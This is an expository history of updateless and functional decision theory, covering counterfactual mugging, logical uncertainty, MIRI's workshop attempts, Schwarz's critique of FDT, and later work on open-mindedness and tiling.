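Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. The AI starts with a balance of $100, and the program runs once for each side of the coin. On tails, it subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100" on the input "tails". On heads, it adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would return "give $100" on that same input. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

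| Output on "tails" | Balance on tails | Balance on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI pays, even though its input is "tails". The difference of $4,950 is the same figure Nesov calculated for the situation before the toss. UDT1 produces it after the toss, without any earlier promise, because it still gives heads a weight of one half.

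Dai noted that Omega must be accurate enough but did not say how accurate. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, whether the AI would pay or refuse. Then:

- paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*a*) = 50 + 5,000*a*
- refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − *a*)) = 5,100 − 5,000*a*

Paying is better when *a* is above 0.505, so Omega only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If its error rates differ between people who would pay and people who wouldn't, paying is better when it raises the chance of a "will pay" prediction by more than one percentage point.

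UDT1 doesn't settle where the weights come from, which was MBlume's question about the urn. Yudkowsky gave a related reason for not fully adopting UDT. If Omega's probabilities are better than yours, and it makes its offer only when they favor the payer, then you should want to be someone who pays even if your own prior makes the bet look bad. A reader replied that UDT can allow for this, because its weights apply to whole worlds, including whether Omega makes the offer in them. The agent should pay if

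P(heads and offer) × prize > P(tails and offer) × price

An agent that knows how Omega picks its offers will then give heads more weight among the worlds where Omega makes an offer. The agent still needs a prior about Omega, but it doesn't have to treat the coin in isolation.

### When updating still works

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI must state the probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn. The world programs cover every order in which the balls might be drawn.

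If the first ball is red, the AI still considers the orders that begin with white, but its answer to the input "red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, which have half the total weight. In 4/9 of those, the second ball is also red. The answer with the best average score is therefore 4/9, which is what an updating agent would say.

UDT1 and updating agree when your response to an observation matters only in worlds where you make that observation. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition because, when the coin lands heads, Omega considers how you would have responded to tails. Good's theorem on free information needs a similar condition, as Schwarz's example of the glance out of the window showed.

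### Green rooms and red rooms

In September 2009, Yudkowsky described a dilemma that involves no predictor but in which updating still seems to lose money. The "coin" is a binary digit of pi that you haven't worked out, so heads and tails each have probability one half. You fall asleep, and 20 copies of you wake up. If the coin is heads, 18 copies are in green rooms and two are in red, and if it is tails, two are in green rooms and 18 are in red. Each copy cares about all the others.

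Yudkowsky then asks everyone in a green room the same question. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The total is 18 − 6 = +$12 on heads and 2 − 54 = −$52 on tails. Before falling asleep, you value a policy of saying yes at

0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = −$20

and would want your copies to say no. But a copy that wakes in a green room updates. Green rooms are nine times as common on heads, so it assigns heads a probability of 90% and values saying yes at

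0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = +$5.60

All the copies in green rooms reason alike and say yes, so the group loses $20 on average. A UDT1 agent keeps the original weights of one half, calculates an expected value of −$20 for "yes", and says no.

Yudkowsky at first saw the dilemma as an argument against *anthropic* reasoning, which treats your own existence and situation as evidence. A reader called Psy-Kosh then posed a version without copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and two red marbles or the reverse, and those who draw green face the same question. Someone with a green marble should clearly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, but the group still loses money if they all say yes.

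The 90% is correct, but the calculation gives each person credit for the whole result. Another reader observed that saying yes would be right if the bet were repeated for every person in a green room. There would then be 18 bets on heads and two on tails, and the expected value in advance would be 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56. In Yudkowsky's dilemma there is only one bet, however many people answer. The two simulations in the argument over Omega's $100 made the same mistake when each took credit for the whole prize.

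The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that an agent could keep the update and divide the responsibility. With 18 people answering on heads and two on tails, saying yes is worth

0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2

and the agent says no. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, but it gives the right answer here. The dilemma therefore shows that an agent which updates must be careful about how it counts a shared decision, and not that it must stop updating. Dividing responsibility doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, where the agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero.

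### UDT1.1: choosing a whole policy

UDT1 had a problem with shared decisions too. In February 2010, Dai described a game in which Omega copies you and tells one copy "1" and the other "2". Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. There are four policies:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
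| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

Under UDT1, the copy that hears "1" considers what would follow from its own output instead of comparing these policies, so it needs to predict what the other copy will do. If it expects the other copy to match it, both A and B look worthless. If it expects the other copy to do the opposite, both look equally good, and it might break the tie by choosing A. The copy that hears "2" can reason the same way and also choose A, in which case they win nothing.

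Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. In McAllister's notation, the algorithm finds the policy *f* that maximizes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E)

and only then looks up its input X and returns *f*(X). Two policies tie for first place in Dai's game, but both copies run the same code and so break the tie in the same way. If they settle on "A on 1, B on 2", each carries out its part and they win the $20.

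One commenter objected that UDT1 didn't need the repair, because a suitable mathematical intuition would let it win. The copy that hears "1" would choose A if it believed the other would choose B, and the other would choose B if it believed the first would choose A. Nesov called this cheating, since the commenter had picked the beliefs to fit an answer he already knew.

The commenter then looked for general conditions that would exclude the losing beliefs. He required the intuition to be certain, and to be right about both what the agent's actual output leads to and what would happen if that one output were different. These conditions exclude both losing policies in Dai's game. If both copies were going to choose A, each would know that switching to B would win the $20, and so would switch.

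The conditions don't work in every game. Suppose instead that the copies win $20 if both choose B, $2 if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. If both are going to choose A, each correctly believes that switching alone would lose the $2, so both stay with A. The 2024 recap *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares UDT1 to a team whose members all want the same thing but choose their moves separately. Such a team can get stuck on a plan that no member can improve alone, even though a better joint plan exists. UDT1.1 compares joint plans directly, so it finds the better one.

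Choosing a whole policy requires an enormous search. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent might have to act, and 2^1,023 policies, or about 10^308. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* points out that the agent also needs to know in advance how its surroundings would respond to each policy.

In August 2009, Nesov called the updateless idea "rather vacuous". He wrote that it achieved reflective consistency "pretty much by definition" and gave little guidance on how to choose a strategy. Yudkowsky defended Dai's version, saying it made the right decision locally, without fixing a whole strategy in advance. UDT1.1 lost that advantage because it ranks complete strategies using the agent's initial probabilities, much as Meacham's theory does.

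Nesov's complaint is fair as far as consistency goes. An agent that always follows the best policy by its original weights will never see a reason to change by those weights, but this can't persuade someone who thinks the weights should change when the coin lands. UDT still has content, because given the weights and a mathematical intuition, it implies that the agent should pay an Omega that is right 51% of the time and refuse one that is right 50%.

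## September 2009 to 2026: the digit-of-pi version and MIRI's later work

A UDT1 agent that has seen the coin land tails still gives weight to the case where it lands heads. Even someone who would refuse to pay can understand why, since the coin could have landed the other way. In September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which could not have been different.

### A mathematical coin

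In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega has found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, so Omega asks you for $100. Before working out the digit, you would think odd and even equally likely, so the case for paying looks the same as with a coin.

To run this game, Omega may have to work out what you would do if a false statement of arithmetic were true. Nesov showed how Omega could do this, using the next digit, which is 5. Since 5 is odd, Omega has to decide whether to give you the $10,000. Suppose you are a program that computes the digit and hands over $100 only if it is odd. You would pay if Omega ran you unchanged, but Omega first replaces the test "is this digit odd?" with "false". The altered program keeps its money, so Omega gives you nothing. A program that pays only on an even digit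 would get the $10,000.

Nesov thought Omega does the same thing with a real coin when it replaces your knowledge of heads with "tails". He concluded that it is a mistake to think a coin could go either way but a logical truth could not.

Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the 10,000th positive integer, or just the number 0. He argued that "what would you do if 1 were even?" has no objective answer, because the answer depends on how Omega chooses to edit your code. An agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite itself so that the edit favored it. If such problems count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent.

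Dai added that the question "What would you do if someone *told* you that the digit was even?" does have an objective answer, since Omega can run your code on that message and observe the output. The problem therefore works for an agent that takes Omega's word. An agent that checks the digit itself would catch the lie, and Omega would then learn only how that agent responds to being lied to.

Nesov replied that all of the program's information about the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can change that procedure and trace the effects. The belief that 1 is odd affects far more of an agent's reasoning, which makes it harder to change in this way, but he saw no difference in principle. Dai later suggested that an agent whose test returns "odd" can't tell whether the digit is odd or Omega has altered its code, and so should act as if it didn't know. This is the simulation argument again,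 and it works only if Omega actually runs an altered copy.

### Deals made in ignorance

Dai returned to the issue in March 2012 in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In its thought experiment, you want only paperclips, and Omega has given you control of the universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. You can make 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have had control and could have made 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples agent asks you to hand over the universe. Before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to swap control, since a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips is better than a 50% chance of 10^10, and the same is true of staples.

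Dai's practical example was two people negotiating the goals of an AI they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI set the weights once it knows more about what it can achieve. He wondered whether they should even bargain as if they knew less than they do, and how far to take this, since they might have made quite different deals if they hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

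Nesov at first said you should keep the universe. A UDT1 agent that sees tails learns which possible world it is in, and it still values the heads world. An agent that computes a digit learns that one of the worlds it considered was never possible, and Nesov gave that world no value. Dai asked what you would do if Omega let you rewrite yourself before you could compute the digit. You would apparently want to become an agent that hands over the universe. Nesov changed his mind several times and admitted that he no longer knew how to decide such cases. Dai said he was in a similar state.

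Another participant in the discussion of Dai's problem turned this into an argument for paying Omega. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will play Nesov's game with the millionth digit of pi. The program can compute the digit, but the AI cannot. Deciding whether the program should pay when Omega asks amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other, so an AI that thinks the parities equally likely will write a program that pays. Telling the program to check the digit first would make no difference, because Omega asks for money only when the digit has the losing parity.

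A LessWrong post later that month asked whether an AI must therefore keep paying when the digit looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. One reader suggested a limit, since nobody would have agreed in advance to pay if 1 equals 1, knowing they would lose. The argument requires an agent to ignore only what its makers couldn't work out, which could be a great deal if the agent is much cleverer than they are.

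### The search for logical priors

MIRI took up the problem at a workshop in September 2013. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), the participants wanted an agent that would pay Omega in the digit-of-pi version but would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet. They thought the agent would need a *logical prior*, a set of weights over mathematical possibilities that the agent's makers could not rule out. Some of these possibilities would be inconsistent theories, such as standard arithmetic plus a false claim about pi.

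The participants first adapted a method by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, which builds a theory by going through possible axioms one at a time. If the theory so far neither proves nor disproves an axiom, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. This produces only consistent theories, so the participants tried allowing any theory without a *short* proof of a contradiction. But the process could then get stuck at an axiom if both it and its negation led to a short proof of a contradiction. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might have made them oscillate forever.

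Next, they gave each theory a score for how likely it was to pass a randomly chosen consistency check. A statement got the score of the best theory containing it, and "A implies B" counted as true if "A and B" scored as high as A alone. This failed when A was the standard axioms of arithmetic and B was the claim that those axioms are consistent. The axioms can't settle B, so adding either B or its negation gives a consistent theory with a perfect score. A then implies both B and its negation, so an Omega can't use this definition to work out what an agent would do.

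The third attempt used the lengths of proofs. Even if an agent will not pay, there may be a fairly short proof of what paying would earn. There are also "spurious" proofs, in which one simulates the agent, finds that it doesn't pay, and derives any result from the contradiction with the assumption that it pays. The participants proposed drawing valid proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely. The probability that an action leads to a given utility is then the chance that a proof drawn from those about the action gives that utility. If each extra step halves a proof's chance of being drawn, a proof three steps shorter than the only other one has an 8/9 chance. The method also works inside an inconsistent theory, so an agent can give half its weight to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is even" and half to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is odd".

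Such an agent would still accept an ordinary bet on the digit without calculating it. To fix this, the participants borrowed an idea from Dai and had the agent choose which program to run next instead of which answer to give. A program that calculates the digit before betting wins under both theories, while a guess wins under only one. In Nesov's game, the best program pays. They called the result UDT1.5 and thought it worked, given a suitable prior. But they had no rule for choosing that prior, so the AI's later decisions would depend on which mathematical facts its makers happened not to know.

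### Policies and logical counterfactuals

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein took two ideas from the earlier theories. One was choosing whole policies, which they credited to Dai and to earlier philosophers. The other was TDT's surgery on the output of the agent's algorithm, which they called a *logical counterfactual* and credited to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

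They used a blackmail case to show why an agent needs both. A researcher has read an AI's source code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it. An agent that compares policies refuses to pay, because a policy of refusing keeps the researcher from releasing the virus.

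In a harder version, the researcher has only the AI's original code, and the AI may rewrite itself before he decides. A CDT agent won't make itself refuse, because the change would come too late to affect the old code, as with Meacham's predictor who acts before the agent is born. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if the agent still judges policies by their causal effects. The agent also has to recognize that the prediction and its own choice come from the same algorithm.

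Soares and Fallenstein could not turn the two ideas into a complete theory. One approach was to draw a graph like those in TDT, but nobody knew how to find every copy of an algorithm in a detailed model of the world, or how to represent an opponent that copies the agent only 80% of the time. The other approach was to search for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and chooses the first policy it can prove leads to the best available outcome. In the blackmail case, it finds a proof that it loses nothing by refusing, so it refuses.

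Proof search goes wrong when someone uses it to evaluate a simpler program. Suppose a program always chooses Low, which earns $1, though Medium would earn $2 and High $3. Since the program provably never chooses Medium, "if it chooses Medium, it earns $3" is true in logic, as is any other statement with the same false condition. The search may then pick Medium as the best choice. An agent that uses the search on itself avoids this error, because if it proved that it would not choose a policy, it could then choose that policy and contradict the proof.

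Even then, being able to predict others can cost the agent money. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this, and the agent does best by writing 1. The agent would be in a stronger position if it could choose its number without first predicting the human's. Nesov's digit-of-pi problem seems to require the same sort of deliberate ignorance.

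### Functional decision theory

MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT) as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, described FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. It appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the rule next to that of CDT. Given an observation x, each theory picks the action a with the highest expected value V:

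- CDT maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph of what depends on what, and "do" for the graph surgery that TDT also uses. In the FDT rule, x appears only as an input to the decision function, and the probabilities are not separately conditioned on x. FDT therefore combines TDT's decision node with UDT's policy of not updating, and an FDT agent pays in Nesov's original problem.

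An agent that refuses to update may still give in to blackmail. In another blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares set the damage at $1,000,000 and the price of avoiding it at $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays.

Some readers on LessWrong complained that FDT had gone back to UDT1 by dropping UDT1.1's choice of whole policies. They were right about the printed rule, which picks one action for one observation and could leave both copies choosing A in Dai's game with two copies. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper.

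The formula also takes the graph G as given. TDT had the same gap, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. To compare two actions, an agent must imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it doesn't give. Dai had objected to something much like this in 2009.

### Schwarz's criticism

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he explained why he thought the theory was wrong and badly presented. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, just once. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz thought this was insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admitted that he could not prove his view from premises that both sides accept.

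Schwarz also questioned the claim that FDT agents do better. He argued that they face blackmail less often, but that among people who do face it, those who pay are better off. One reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent never receives the threat, so the case in which it loses is impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors were very reliable, not perfect. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare theories by their results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Yudkowsky and Joyce's Rachel had disagreed on the same point in Newcomb's problem.

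LessWrong user dxu defended FDT by arguing that the "you" in the story might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably is if you refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten real people who refuse. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. His reply seems right if the blackmailer makes predictions without simulating anyone, for the reason Nesov gave in 2009. A defender of FDT can still argue that refusing is the better policy, but that returns to the original dispute.

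Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children is harder to answer. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a miserable life is worth 10 to him, a happy one 100 and never existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance that his father's choice matched his own, and that he would exist anyway in the other 5% of cases. Under FDT, having children is then worth 10 and not having them is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. So he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position would be happy.

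The case resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker, with the father as the driver, except that the father and son use the same decision theory and the father doesn't predict what his son will do. Anyone who cooperates with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma already accepts that a shared theory can be enough to link two people's choices, so a consistent defender of FDT probably has to accept the miserable life too.

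Schwarz's technical objection was that nobody has a good account of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. If an agent supposes that FDT gives an output it doesn't give, ordinary logic lets the agent derive both that box B is full and that it is empty. Proof-based UDT had the same problem. Schwarz suggested supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change, having the agent imagine running a different function. They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the new one's output. They regarded the missing account as a technical gap, since people reason well enough about what others would have predicted.

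Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A CDT agent too proud to give in, even to avoid ruin, is safe from blackmail. An engineer could likewise build a CDT agent that likes to honor bets it would have accepted, and it would pay Omega. His approach produces much of the behavior that FDT's supporters want without a new decision theory, although someone has to choose the right values in advance.

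### After 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. He then decided that his criticism of MIRI was unfair, since he didn't remember objecting when it sent him drafts. UDT had once seemed to solve several problems together, and nobody knew then how long the remaining ones would stay open.

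One of those problems concerns values that refer to oneself. Suppose you are selfish and about to be copied. Beforehand, you may want the two copies to share their money, but afterwards each copy wants to keep its own. UDT1 avoids the conflict because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, with no way to mark one of the people in them as "me". This helps only agents without such selfish values.

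The 2024 posts on UDT1.01 described work toward a version of UDT that a computer could eventually run, and attributed much of the difficulty to how much the agent's prior must contain. For any policy, some possible environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other, so no agent can learn to do well in all environments. The posts proposed considering only environments with enough structure for an agent to learn who is predicting it and how accurately.

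Abram Demski, who had worked on decision theory at MIRI, looked at what happens when the prior seems wrong. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega collects your $100, then returns a week later and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. The odds are still even by your prior, so you pay again. After a year of weekly visits you have lost $5,200, though the same calculation favored every payment. Paying once to honor a bet you would have made may seem reasonable, but it is much harder to accept paying for the rest of your life over a single toss.

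A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explained that the original proposal let an "open-minded" agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it changes its mind about how to choose a prior. Seeing tails meets neither condition, so Omega's second visit alone gives the agent no reason to stop paying. Open-mindedness does help when the prior left something out, which is a more likely fault in any real agent.

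Demski noted in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents *tile*, meaning that they keep their important properties as they change themselves or build successors. Tiling is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from reflective consistency. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions are safe ran into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead considers agents that maximize expected utility, and sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. These results don't resolve objections from someone who rejects the agent's prior.

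*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes taking the disagreement out of decision theory. It treats paying as something like cooperation with your past self, and keeps the same recommendations. This makes paying over a digit of pi easier to understand, since you once didn't know the digit and would have welcomed the bet. This view is less natural when the predictor acted before you existed, because you had no past self then to cooperate with.
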